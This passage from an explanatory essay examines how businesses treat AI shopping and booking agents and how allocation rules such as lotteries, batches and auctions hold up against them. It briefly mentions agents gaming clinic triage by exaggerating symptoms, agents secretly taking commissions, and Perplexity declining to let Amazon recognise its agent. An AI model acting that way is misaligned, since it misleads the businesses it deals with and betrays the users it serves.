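which is when *p* is below about 2.4 percent. One fraudster among 40 programs is enough to make the shop turn away the other 39.

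Often a website's owner hasn't thought about agents. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, changed its default settings for new sites on 15 September. According to Engadget, the defaults now block agents on pages that show ads, unless the owner changes them.

Each way of treating agents favours different users. If a shop blocks every agent, people who struggle to use the site themselves lose most. If it admits any agent that behaves like a customer, users do better with an agent that is hard to recognise, such as one that works inside their own browser. If it admits only agents whose providers have signed a deal with it, users of large providers do best, while someone who runs the open-source OpenClaw at home has no provider to sign for her.

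### Companies that keep agents out

Amazon blocked Muse about two weeks after the launch. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amazon said that it hadn't known about the agent in advance or authorised it, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said in its announcement that these details go into secure storage and that Muse can't see passwords. Both statements could be true, since Meta's systems may store a password that the AI model never reads. Amazon has since extended the block to agents from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to *The Alexa Exception* in the newsletter AI Central, while Amazon's own agents continue to buy from other shops.

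Amazon also has advertising income to protect. Many shoppers start their search on Amazon, and EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* argues that the company could lose influence over what they buy if they start with an agent instead. Ads might still have value, though, since sponsored slots strongly influenced the agent in the CAVEAT test.

United Airlines banned agents from booking its flights on 11 November, including through travel agencies. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United was concerned that sharing login details could expose customers' data and lead to unwanted purchases. United also said an agent could break federal rules, because passengers must confirm at check-in that their bags contain nothing dangerous. That is a good reason to require a person to check in,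 but it doesn't explain a ban on booking.

United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, explained the airline's restrictions on AI agents by saying, "I don't want to create another middleman," according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* reports that JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry AI companies will eventually want payment for bookings. The airline analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that flight searches also cost airlines money, and that a surge of agents would increase those costs. United still lets people find fares with AI search tools, as long as a person makes the booking.

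Reports differ on whether Delta blocks booking agents. Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026) lists it among the companies that do. But Engadget reports that Delta said only that it had no connection through which outside agents could book, and did not confirm that it deliberately blocks any. The travel magazine Afar reports that Delta and Southwest let approved agents help find or book flights if the traveller signs in and pays the airline directly. The airline can then still try to sell the traveller a better seat.

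Banks have the strongest security case for keeping agents out. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said some agents move money by using a customer's login and reading the screen, which he called "not secure". He warned that customers who share their login details could be responsible if the agent does something they didn't want. Charles Schwab also blocks agents from accounts.

Banks profit from customers who don't shop around, and The Good Men Project's *No Clicks, No Ads, No Traffic* points out that an agent could move savings to an account that pays more. Someone who keeps $10,000 in an account paying 0.1 percent when another bank pays 4 percent forgoes $390 a year in interest.

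One way to judge how much security matters to a company is to ask whether it would accept an agent with its own login and strict limits. A bank that objects to shared passwords should accept one, but an airline that doesn't want a middleman would refuse the agent however it logged in.

Meta replied to the blocks by saying that a business that rejects a personal agent also rejects the customer using it. Businesses don't yet risk losing many customers this way. In a survey by the travel research firm Skift, cited by Afar, 2 percent of leisure travellers were willing to let an agent book a ticket on its own. Most people whose agent United turns away will probably book the flight themselves.

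### Companies that make deals

Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents whose providers pay for its data licence, according to Infobae. Charging for access is easy to defend, since Yelp sells advertising and agents don't look at ads. But a flat fee can favour large providers. If a licence cost $1 million a year, a provider with 10 million users would pay 10 cents per user, and one with 10,000 users would pay $100 per user. A fee per search would be fairer to small providers, though it would still shut out free agents that nobody funds.

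Meta has agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and Shopify's chief executive announced that Muse would be able to check out at every Shopify store. AI Central reports that Shopify's orders from AI grew by nearly 200 percent in a year, compared with about 12 percent for orders from ordinary search. The AI figure may be so high only because there were very few such orders to begin with.

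In October, Walmart announced the most detailed arrangement. According to AI Central, Walmart's Agent Gateway gives approved agents from ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse a direct connection to its stock and checkout. Customers will be able to set a spending cap for each agent or approve every purchase. Walmart's returns policy also applies when an agent doesn't act as intended, so a user whose agent orders the wrong item can return it. JPMorgan can't offer such a simple remedy when an agent transfers money to a thief, because the thief won't return it.

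Direct connections can also be much faster than clicking through web pages. Afar's reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a flight to Cancún. The agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare, while Google's ordinary AI search found one for $138 less in under ten seconds. One search is weak evidence, but it gives businesses that want bookings from agents a reason to build direct connections for them.

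Like Muse's link to OpenTable, these partnerships can limit what a user finds. If Muse can buy a kettle from Walmart for $30 but can't shop on Amazon, where the same kettle costs $24, the user may overpay by $6. Amazon's block causes this as much as Meta's partnership does.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main US court case on whether a company can keep agents out began before Muse existed. Amazon told Perplexity, before the release of Comet, that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Both prohibit accessing a computer without permission.

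In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while a case continues) against Perplexity. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with its users' permission but without Amazon's, according to The Decoder's *US appeals court allows Perplexity's AI shopping agent back on Amazon*. The injunction was on hold by early April while Perplexity appealed.

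On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The main question was who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet's agent takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court held that "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" was the customer, not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court therefore found Amazon unlikely to win its claims under either law.

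*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then pursued an amended complaint. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of it but let Amazon's claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Perplexity has won on the injunction, but the case is still undecided.

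When Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court was judging Amazon's chances under two laws at an early stage of the case. It did not order Amazon to serve anybody's agent, and Amazon blocked Muse about seven weeks later without any court's help. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in saying that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

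The ruling may also protect Muse less than it protects Comet. Comet runs in a browser on the user's own computer, but Muse visits Amazon from a computer in Meta's cloud. A court might still decide that the user is the visitor because she told Muse what to do, but that is harder to argue when the computer belongs to Meta.

The legal question reflects a disagreement about whether people have a right to choose who represents them. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, argues that an agent acting for a user should have the same rights as a human user. His argument has some merit. An executive's assistant can log in to his Amazon account and order for him without Amazon knowing. Most people can't afford a personal assistant, as the blog Educated Guesswork notes, so blocking agents limits this convenience to those who can.

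Amazon replies in its *Statement about Perplexity* that companies that buy on a customer's behalf should act openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps and the restaurants they take orders for. Some delivery apps used to list restaurants without asking, and restaurants' objections led California to ban the practice from 2021. That history supports Amazon's principle, though not its description of how delivery apps behave. The comparison is weaker for an agent that uses a customer's own account to buy one kettle, but stronger for a provider whose software does this for millions of people, because a single security flaw at the provider could expose all their accounts.

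### How an agent can prove whom it acts for

A shop would have less reason to block every program if an agent could show who had sent it and what it was allowed to do. A password is poor proof, because the shop can't tell whether the customer, her agent or a thief is using it.

With a delegated credential, the user doesn't have to share her password with the agent. She signs in on the shop's own page and chooses what the agent may do. The shop then gives the agent a token, a long string of characters that stands for that permission. The shop can make the token expire, and the user can cancel it without changing her password. Many websites already do this through a standard called OAuth.

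Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, which is built on OAuth, in October with Sierra, a maker of customer-service agents for businesses. Other partners included Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and Instinct, the company whose agent had queried Resy so often. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, an agent starts with guest access, which may be enough to check whether a kettle is in stock. For anything that needs an account, the customer signs in and grants either read-only or write access. The business decides whether the agent then uses its web pages, a direct connection or the business's own agent.

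The same "write access" permission might let an agent change a delivery date or spend $900. Payments and more detailed limits are only possible additions to the protocol. Melamorsicata's *Il tuo agente AI farà shopping al posto tuo. Ma ti fidi?* (2026) objects that the protocol leaves users to understand these permissions and withdraw them when necessary.

Signed requests prove which company's software is visiting. The provider keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Before its agent sends a request, the provider computes

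signature = Sign(request, private key)

and the shop checks that

Verify(request, signature, public key) = true

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so another program can't pretend to be Muse as easily as it can pretend to be Chrome. The request normally includes the time, which stops anyone who copies it from reusing it later.

A payment mandate, used in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, goes further by recording what the user agreed to buy. She signs it with her own key, either for a particular basket at a particular price or in advance for any purchase that meets her conditions. If she later denies ordering something, the shop and the bank can check the mandate.

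| Proof | What it shows | What it leaves open | What it costs in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The visitor knows the password | Who is visiting | The agent can see the whole account |
| Delegated credential | The account holder gave this agent access | Whether she wanted this purchase | The shop can see which agent she uses and record what it does |
| Signed request | Which provider's software sent it | Whether any user asked for it | Little if a provider's users share a key, but a key for each user could let sites track her |
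| Payment mandate | The user approved this basket or these conditions | Whether the agent chose well | Others may learn what she wants and the most she would pay |

A mandate signed in advance can cost a buyer money in a negotiation. If the buyer of the bicycle signs one for "up to $100" and the seller can read it, she learns the most he will pay. His bank could instead check the limit and tell the seller only whether it will pay. Stripe does something similar for Muse's users by issuing a single-use card number that works only for the purchase they approved.

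None of these methods shows that an agent is loyal to its user. An agent that took a commission to pick the worse hotel could have a valid token, a valid signature and a signed mandate.

There are also several competing standards. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol starts from payment, while Meta's standard starts from sign-in, according to Melamorsicata. Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple did not join Meta's standard. But Amazon and Meta both sit on the technical council of another, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google introduced in January, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. Amazon may therefore object mainly to other companies setting the terms for agents, rather than to agents themselves.

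The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage common ways for agents to identify themselves and act securely for users. A common standard would let a small provider's agent prove as much about itself as Meta's can. But NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and a website could still refuse to let in an agent whose proof is valid.

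### Public services and people without an agent

Agent access matters more to users of Great Britain's public driving-test booking system than to Amazon shoppers. Learner drivers can't take the test with another provider, while shoppers whose agents can't use Amazon can buy a kettle elsewhere.

Public services already have rules about who may act for someone else. Britain's tax authority gives tax advisers their own login, and each client can authorise an adviser. In England, a doctor's surgery can let a carer manage a patient's online account through the carer's own login. The US Social Security Administration accepts only individuals, not firms, as representatives in benefit claims, and tells people not to use another person's online account, even with written permission.

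These rules were meant for human helpers. An AI agent isn't an individual, so a user who wants its help generally has to let it log in as her. That gives it far more power than it needs. An agent asked to move an appointment could also read her medical history or change the bank account that receives her benefits. A service could solve this by issuing a delegated credential that only lets the agent find and book appointments.

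Yelp's solution would be a bad one for public services. If a health service admitted only agents whose providers had paid or signed a deal, a patient's chance of an early appointment could depend on which company's agent she used. A public service could instead publish its technical requirements and admit any agent that meets them, including one that a charity runs for people who can't use computers.

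Blocking agents can also hurt people who don't use one. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, warned that it will make browsing more annoying for everyone, Infobae reports. AI can already solve many picture puzzles reliably, according to Tech Policy Press. If a booking site makes its puzzles harder in response, a patient with poor eyesight may fail a test that another patient's agent passes.

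Doctors' surgeries in England have to take requests by phone and in person as well as online, so a patient could still phone. But phoning helps her only if there are appointments left when she gets through.

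## Allocation rules and how they hold up against agents

The allocation rule affects whether any appointments are left when a patient gets through on the phone. First come, first served rewards checking constantly and acting fast, and agents do both better than people. Restaurants, clinics and public offices can choose other rules, each of which changes what an agent can do for its user.

### A lottery instead of a race

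In 2014, many Syrian refugees in Beirut wanted visa appointments at a German consulate. The appointments were free, but resellers' software booked them almost as soon as they came online. People paid up to $500 for appointments at the consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. The German Foreign Office tried adding appointments, releasing cancelled ones after a delay and giving some out by email, but the resellers carried on. It also contacted a group of economists.

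Hakimov, Heller and colleagues proposed a lottery in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (2019; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021). An office puts a batch of appointments online and collects requests for a fixed period, such as a day. If there are enough appointments, everyone gets one, and if not, a computer picks the winners at random. Cancelled appointments go into the next batch.

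If 1,000 people enter a lottery for 100 places, each has a 10 percent chance, whether an agent applied for them in the first second or they applied themselves hours later. An agent gains nothing by checking the page 150 times a minute. A lottery can also take into account which times people prefer. Applicants rank the slots, the computer puts the applicants in random order, and each in turn gets the highest slot on their list that is still free. Nobody can do better by submitting a false ranking, so an agent doesn't need bargaining skill, only an accurate idea of when its user is free.

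*Allocation of online appointments* (Hagenbach and Kübler, 2021) suggests that the French offices where foreigners apply for residence permits collect appointment requests over a week. Some of these offices release appointments at a set hour, such as midnight on Sunday, and the rush can overwhelm the site. A week-long window would spread out visits to the site. It would also give unsuccessful applicants a record of their attempts, which matters because some people have had to go to court to get an appointment and show the judge that they had been trying for weeks.

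A lottery also has drawbacks. It ignores how much people want or need a place, and about 35 percent of people who enter ten draws with a 10 percent chance in each will lose all ten. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving people more lottery tickets the longer they have waited. The office should then keep each request open automatically. Otherwise, people with agents will collect tickets faster than people who apply by hand, because an agent would never miss a draw.

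A restaurant also can't spend a day collecting requests for a table that someone has just cancelled for tonight. It could instead let people register in advance for any table that evening and draw a name from the list when one comes free. The winner would need a reasonable time to reply, because a person in a meeting can't accept as quickly as an agent can.

### Why resale stops paying

The model behind the proposal has *m* places and *n* people, each of whom knows the value *v* of a place to her. A reseller can enter the market at a cost *c* and set a price *p*. People see the price and either hire him or apply on their own. He then learns how many clients he has and decides how many places to request.

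Under first come, first served, he books all *m* places before anyone else can. He uses invented names, and when he has a client, he cancels a booking and instantly rebooks it in the client's name. The office can check passports at the door and find nothing wrong. People who apply themselves get nothing, so everyone who values a place at more than *p* hires him. His profit is

*p* × (number of clients or *m*, whichever is smaller) − *c*

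In the batch system, every request has the same chance of success, *m* ÷ *N*, where *N* is the total number of requests and is larger than *m*. A person who applies on her own can expect to gain (*m* ÷ *N*) × *v*. If she hires the reseller, who refunds her if he fails, she can expect to gain (*m* ÷ *N*) × (*v* − *p*). That is less at any price above zero, so she has no reason to hire him.

He can't improve his offer by adding invented applicants, because if he cancels a place won in an invented name, it goes back into the next draw. If 50 of the 1,000 people hire him and he sends only their requests, about five will win. Adding 4,000 invented names would cut every request's chance from 10 to 2 percent, so only about one client would win.

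The design needs both the batch and the ban on changing names. If the office banned name changes but kept first come, first served, applicants would give their real names to the fastest reseller in advance. Personal agents already apply in their users' real names, so only the batch removes their speed advantage.

Hakimov and colleagues found one way a reseller might still make money, which is to threaten to flood the lottery with millions of invented requests unless somebody hires him. Once he has a client, flooding would hurt her chances and his income, so he stops. One person who badly wants a place might pay him, and everyone else would benefit. But in the model, he can expect only about one client, and one fee is unlikely to cover his costs. A small refundable deposit on each request would make the threat too expensive to carry out.

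### The laboratory test

Hakimov and colleagues tested the model with 240 people in Berlin. In each group, one person played the reseller and five played appointment seekers. Each round had four appointments; in some rounds all five seekers wanted one, and in others only three did. An appointment was worth between 50 and 100 points to each seeker, and entering the market cost the reseller 150 points. Everyone played under both systems. The table gives averages for the last five rounds of each condition, after people had gained some experience.

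| System and demand | Resellers who entered | Reseller's profit per round | Seeker's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, five seekers | 79% | 22.8 points | 37 points |
| First come, three seekers | 47% | −20.3 points | 55 points |
| Batch, five seekers | 20.5% | −22.7 points | 69 points |
| Batch, three seekers | 7.5% | −10 points | 74 points |

(The researchers adjusted the seekers' gains for the fact that only four of five could get an appointment. The most they could expect was 75 points.)

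Resellers took a while to learn to stay out. With five seekers, 29 of the 40 resellers entered when the batch system first replaced first come, first served. By the last round under those conditions, only six did. Many of those who kept entering tried to block the system with fake requests, and they lost money.

Some seekers also refused to buy from resellers under first come, first served, even when the price was less than the appointment was worth to them. They did this about a quarter of the time, which partly explains why resellers earned less than the 70 points a round that the model predicted.

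Resellers move places towards people who will pay more for them, so a lottery loses something by removing resellers. The loss was small here. In rounds where all four appointments went to seekers, who were ranked from 1 to 5 by how much they valued an appointment, with 1 the highest, the winners' average rank was 2.88 under first come, first served and 3.01 under the batch system.

The experiment directly supports the claim that a batch lottery discourages resale, though all the appointments in it were equally good. It included no personal agents, but the rule itself implies that a fast agent would have no advantage over a slow one, because the order of requests doesn't affect the draw.

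### The same argument in financial markets

Stock exchanges had this problem before restaurants did. Say a share is on offer at $100.00 when news makes it worth $100.10. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so the first of ten fast traders to respond gains ten cents a share and the other nine get nothing. Each trader therefore has a reason to pay for a faster connection, even though the extra speed doesn't make the share worth more.

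*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) proposes that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a second, and then match them all at a single price. The ten traders' orders would arrive in the same batch, so they would have to outbid each other until the price reached about $100.10. The seller would get the ten cents, and being a millisecond ahead would usually be worth nothing. In a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish and colleagues added that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast, whereas batches allow for their limits. A booking page that crashes under the load of requests at noon has the same design flaw as a continuous market.

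In a stock exchange's batch, the highest bidders win, but an office that gives appointments away has to draw lots. One second is long enough for a batch when all the serious competitors are computers, but not when some people book without agents. One-second batches at a restaurant would stop agents from racing each other, but anyone booking by hand would still be too late.

### One entry per person

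A lottery only works if people can't buy extra chances. If one user's agent enters her under five names and the other 999 people enter once, there are 1,004 entries for 100 places. Her chance of winning at least one place is

1 − (904 × 903 × 902 × 901 × 900) ÷ (1,004 × 1,003 × 1,002 × 1,001 × 1,000) ≈ 41%

Other people's chances would barely change, so no one would notice. But if everyone copied her, there would be 5,000 entries, and each person's chance would be back to just under 10 percent, because about four of the 100 places would go to people who had already won one.

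The US lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, shows how common multiple entries can become. Several employers could enter the same worker, and each entry had its own chance. For the 2025 fiscal year, the immigration agency began drawing people instead of entries, so a worker with five entries had the same chance as a worker with one. According to Faegre Drinker's *H-1B Cap Reached for Fiscal Year 2026 and Potential Process Changes Ahead*, entries for people who had more than one fell from 408,891 for 2024 (54 percent of all eligible entries) to 47,314 for 2025 and 7,828 for 2026 (2 percent).

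The new rule probably doesn't deserve all the credit. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reported the agency's announcement that it had conducted extensive fraud investigations, revoked petitions and begun referring cases for prosecution. These actions may have deterred some employers. But the rule removed the reason for entering a worker twice, which investigations can't do.

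An immigration agency can count people by their passports. A restaurant usually has only a phone number or an email address, and a person can get several of each. Proof of personhood is a way of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, ideally without revealing who she is. In one design, she gets a secret number from an organisation that has checked she is real and hasn't issued her one before. Her device then combines it with the restaurant's name:

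code = H(secret number, restaurant's name)

H is a function that always gives the same result for the same inputs but is practically impossible to reverse. If she enters twice, the restaurant sees the same code and can reject the second entry. Another restaurant sees a different code, so the two can't compare records to track her. In a full system, her device must also prove that the secret number is genuine without revealing it.

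Somebody still has to do the original identity check, and some people can't pass it. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people have no official proof of identity. British government research from 2021 found that about 4 percent of eligible voters had no photo ID in which they were still recognisable. If 40 of the 1,000 applicants can't prove who they are, they lose their 10 percent chance of a place, while everyone else's chance rises only to 10.4 percent. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises instead. That helps people without documents, but only if they can reach a scanner and are willing to use it. Regulators in Kenya and Spain have also suspended the project over how it handles personal data. A public service would do better to accept several kinds of proof, including a visit to an office or a letter from a social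 worker.

Proof of personhood also doesn't stop people from lending their names. A user can ask four relatives who have no interest in the restaurant to enter, which gives her the same 41 percent chance if the restaurant doesn't check who turns up. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that the batch system is unlikely to work for events such as big concerts, where checking everyone's ID is too much trouble. A restaurant has few enough guests to check the name on each booking. For a table for four, it could ask for all four names and reject any that appear in another request, though some diners would object to giving them.

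A limit at one restaurant doesn't restrict what an agent does elsewhere. If ten restaurants each run a lottery with a 10 percent chance, a user whose agent enters all ten has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one table, while someone who enters one by hand has a 10 percent chance. A booking service used by all ten could cap the number of open requests per person for the same evening. A cap is easier to apply to driving tests, because a single agency runs the booking system.

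### Deposits and waiting lists

Restaurants often take deposits because they discourage no-shows, but deposits do much less against resellers. If a reseller books 100 tables with a $25 deposit on each and sells 70 of them for $40, he takes in $2,800. Even if he loses the deposits on the other 30, he keeps $2,050 before other costs. Hakimov and colleagues expect that resellers would raise their prices to cover such losses, and that cancellation fees would have much the same effect. A large enough deposit could drive resellers out, but it would also drive out diners who can't spare the money.

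Agents can also make deposits less effective against spare bookings. Suppose a user holds tables at three restaurants that refund deposits until noon on the day. Her agent can cancel two of them at 11:59 every time, so the spare tables cost her nothing. Those two restaurants then have only an afternoon to fill the tables. An earlier deadline or a small nonrefundable booking fee would help. With a $5 fee, three bookings would cost her $15.

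A waiting list also removes the race once people have joined it. A reseller can't swap names on it, because a cancelled place goes to the next person in line. But people join long before they need anything. Hakimov and colleagues mention that the wait for rented flats in Stockholm had reached 20 years and parents were signing up newborn babies. An agent could put its user on every list in the city the day she installed it. The service could ask people to confirm every few months that they still want a place, but an agent could do that too. Limiting how many lists a person can be on at once would work better, because a user at the limit would have to give up one place in line to get another.

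### Places kept for the phone or the front desk

Ireland had to reopen some immigration offices after resellers took over online appointments, according to Hagenbach and Kübler. But keeping some places off the internet can easily hurt people who don't have agents, even though it seems like an obvious way to protect them.

Suppose 150 of the 1,000 applicants can only phone, and the service keeps 20 of the 100 places for callers. If only those 150 people call, each has a 13.3 percent chance, compared with 9.4 percent for people in the online lottery. But if everyone who loses the online lottery also phones, 920 people compete for the 20 places, and those who can only phone have about a 2 percent chance. In a single lottery open to everyone, they would have had a 10 percent chance.

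So the service should usually accept requests by phone, online and in person, and put them all in one draw. Callers could ring at any time during the week, so getting an engaged tone at first wouldn't hurt their chances. Having an agent make the call would hardly matter, since the one-entry rule would still apply. Staff would have to answer more calls, but over several days instead of all at eight in the morning.

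Requiring people to come in person stops software from taking places on its own, but it also brings back queues, which disadvantage people who work, live far away or find it hard to stand. Hakimov and colleagues considered giving cancelled appointments to people waiting in line at the office, and pointed out that those who hated queuing would still pay a reseller who could guarantee them an online slot.

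### Judging who needs a place most

Giving every patient an equal chance at a medical appointment works poorly if some are seriously ill. A clinic can instead ask patients to describe their problems and give priority to the most urgent cases. This favours patients who describe their symptoms well, and they aren't necessarily the sickest.

An agent could give the clinic more information than a hurried call would. The woman with the painful knee might tell a receptionist only that it hurts, but her agent could ask her beforehand whether the knee is hot or swollen, whether she can put weight on it and whether she has a fever, and pass on the answers. People who speak the language badly or play down their illnesses would gain the most.

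The same skill can also help an agent exaggerate. After thousands of requests, a provider could work out which phrases get early appointments, and its agents could steer every user towards them. Someone who had one bad morning may truthfully say, "Sometimes I can't put weight on it." Staff would soon learn as little from these phrases as from an "urgent" box that every agent ticks.

The clinic then has to check, which costs money. In the earlier medical example, an appointment was worth $130 to each of 100 people and $30 to each of the other 900. Suppose a nurse can assess a patient by phone for $5 and correctly classifies 90 percent of urgent patients and 90 percent of less urgent ones. If more than 100 people pass the assessment, the clinic draws lots among them.

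| Who claims to be urgent | Cost of assessments | Urgent patients who get appointments | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks, and the clinic draws lots | $0 | 10 | $4,000 |
| The 100 urgent patients and 100 others | $1,000 | 90 | $11,000 |
| Everyone | $5,000 | 50 | $3,000 |

When everyone claims to be urgent, the nurse passes 90 patients who are and 90 who aren't. The clinic still reaches five times as many urgent patients as a lottery would, but here the assessments cost more than the improvement is worth. If the illnesses were more serious, the assessments would easily be worth the money. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that exaggeration does harm even when the staff catch most of it.

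Checking only some claims takes less work, but it deters exaggeration only if there is a penalty. If the clinic checks one claim in ten and always catches a false one, a person who would gain $30 from exaggerating still has a 90 percent chance of getting it. To deter her, the penalty must exceed 0.9 × 30 ÷ 0.1, or $270. Such a penalty might work for a restaurant that gives priority to birthdays, but a clinic can hardly punish people for mistaking indigestion for a heart attack, because some people with real heart attacks would then hesitate to call.

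Evidence is more reliable when an agent can't rewrite it. US hospitals used to move patients up the liver transplant list by putting them in intensive care. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Jason Snyder, 2010) found that after the rules stopped counting intensive care in 2002, its use fell most sharply in areas with several competing transplant centres. The new system relied on blood tests. An agent can't change its user's test results, though it can improve her description of her symptoms. But most people asking for a GP appointment haven't had a test yet, so the clinic has to rely on what they or their agents report.

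### Prices and auctions

A restaurant could also sell its tables to the people who would pay most. In one kind of auction, the 1,000 people submit secret bids, the 100 highest bidders win, and each winner pays the 101st bid. If that bid is $60, someone who bid $90 pays $60. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she can't gain by bidding less than the table is worth to her. A cheap agent can therefore do as well as an expensive one, as long as it knows what the table is worth to its user. If winners paid their own bids, an agent better at guessing the other bids would save its user money.

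The auction also removes the race, and the money goes to the restaurant instead of a reseller. Hakimov and colleagues observe that restaurants might not mind choosing the customers who will pay most. But a high bid doesn't show whether a person wants the table badly or is just rich. Two people may want a dinner equally, though one can bid $200 and the other $30.

Agents can still cheat in an auction by keeping their bids low together, as with the three people bidding for a flat. The restaurant could also cheat by reading the bids and adding a false one just below the lowest winning bid. An independent auctioneer would make this harder, though it may not be worth the trouble for a $60 table.

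A service can also combine auctions and lotteries. Some Chinese cities auction a limited number of car licence plates and others allocate theirs by lottery, and economists have studied combinations of the two. If a restaurant auctioned 50 of its 100 places at $60 each and gave away the rest by lottery, it would raise $3,000. People who can't pay would have a smaller chance of getting a place than in a full lottery, unless the restaurant used the money to add places.

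### Equal budgets for every user

If unequal wealth is the main problem with auctions, one solution is to stop people from bidding with their own money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, suggests giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. In another example from the paper, two personal assistants bid for the same holiday accommodation. The one that gives way receives some currency from the other and can spend it on something its user cares about more.

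The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells to spend. The result passes his envy test if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover clamshells to their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and both want a Friday table and a Saturday class. Ana values the table at 70 credits and the class at 30, while Ben values them at 40 and 60. The higher bidder gets each item for the amount the other person bid.

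| | Wins | Pays | Credits left | Own result is worth | The other's result would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Table | 40 | 60 | 130 | 100 |
| Ben | Class | 30 | 70 | 130 | 100 |

Neither envies the other. If they had bid with money and Ben were much richer, he might have won both. Users with budgets also have to choose, which helps because agents can otherwise ask for everything without any effort. A user who spends most of her credits on Friday's table has fewer left for Saturday's class, so her agent has a reason to skip places she hardly wants.

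Tomašev and colleagues raise two objections to their own system. More capable agents may bid more cleverly, so equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. The system also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them. The method used at the Wharton business school partly addresses the first objection. Since 2013, its students have received nearly equal budgets of artificial money for course places. They report which courses they want and how much, and one central program works out prices and picks the best timetable each student can afford, so students don't bid themselves. A booking service could do the same, giving every user an equally good bidder. Users would still need help describing what they want, and some agents would be better at that than others.

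Equal budgets also don't suit people with unequal needs. Someone with a chronic illness may need twenty medical appointments a year, while her neighbour needs one. If both got the same credits, she would run out by March. Feeding America, a US network of food banks, deals with a similar problem by giving larger budgets of artificial money to food banks that serve more poor people. The food banks use this money to bid for truckloads of food. A health service that did the same would have to judge each patient's need when it set her budget, and agents could exaggerate their users' needs at that point instead.

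The budgets must also stay separate from ordinary money. If Ben can buy Ana's credits for $50, richer users will end up with most of them. Tomašev and colleagues think some exchange with ordinary money might be possible, but only with rules that protect the credits' purpose.

### Agents that trade claims

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, wants agents to trade far more freely. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* extends Ronald Coase's reasoning about transaction costs to everyday conflicts, which cheap agents could settle through very small private deals. In one example, a delivery truck's agent finds that residents of a street, including a child with asthma, want a high price for letting diesel trucks through, so it either pays them or takes another route.

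Applied to scarce places, Krier's proposal would let whoever holds a place sell it. Suppose a lottery gives a table to someone who values it at $40, while someone who lost values it at $90. The winner could sell the table to the loser for $65, and each would gain $25. Without trade, that combined gain of $50 is lost.

Krier answers some obvious objections. Governments could provide a basic agent to people who can't afford one, as they provide public defenders, or give out vouchers for agents. Krier expects computing costs to keep falling and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. For community decisions, agents could use equal votes instead of money. Krier also accepts that somebody has to decide who owns what before any trading starts, which is a political choice that affects who ends up richer.

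The phone comparison is the weakest of these answers. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on a smaller model got worse prices than people whose agents ran on a larger one from the same company. A basic agent would spare its user the disadvantage of having no agent, but she could still lose out to someone with a better one.

Wealth is a harder problem. In Krier's example, a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute his land at a low price because he needs cash now, even if the harm exceeds the factory's gain. A patient who is behind on her rent might likewise sell her appointment for $100. Both sides would agree, but the clinic would see the richer patient instead of the sicker one. Krier would let an emergency override the price, so that other agents clear the road for free when a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital. But free passage gives agents a reason to claim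 false emergencies, so someone still has to check the claims.

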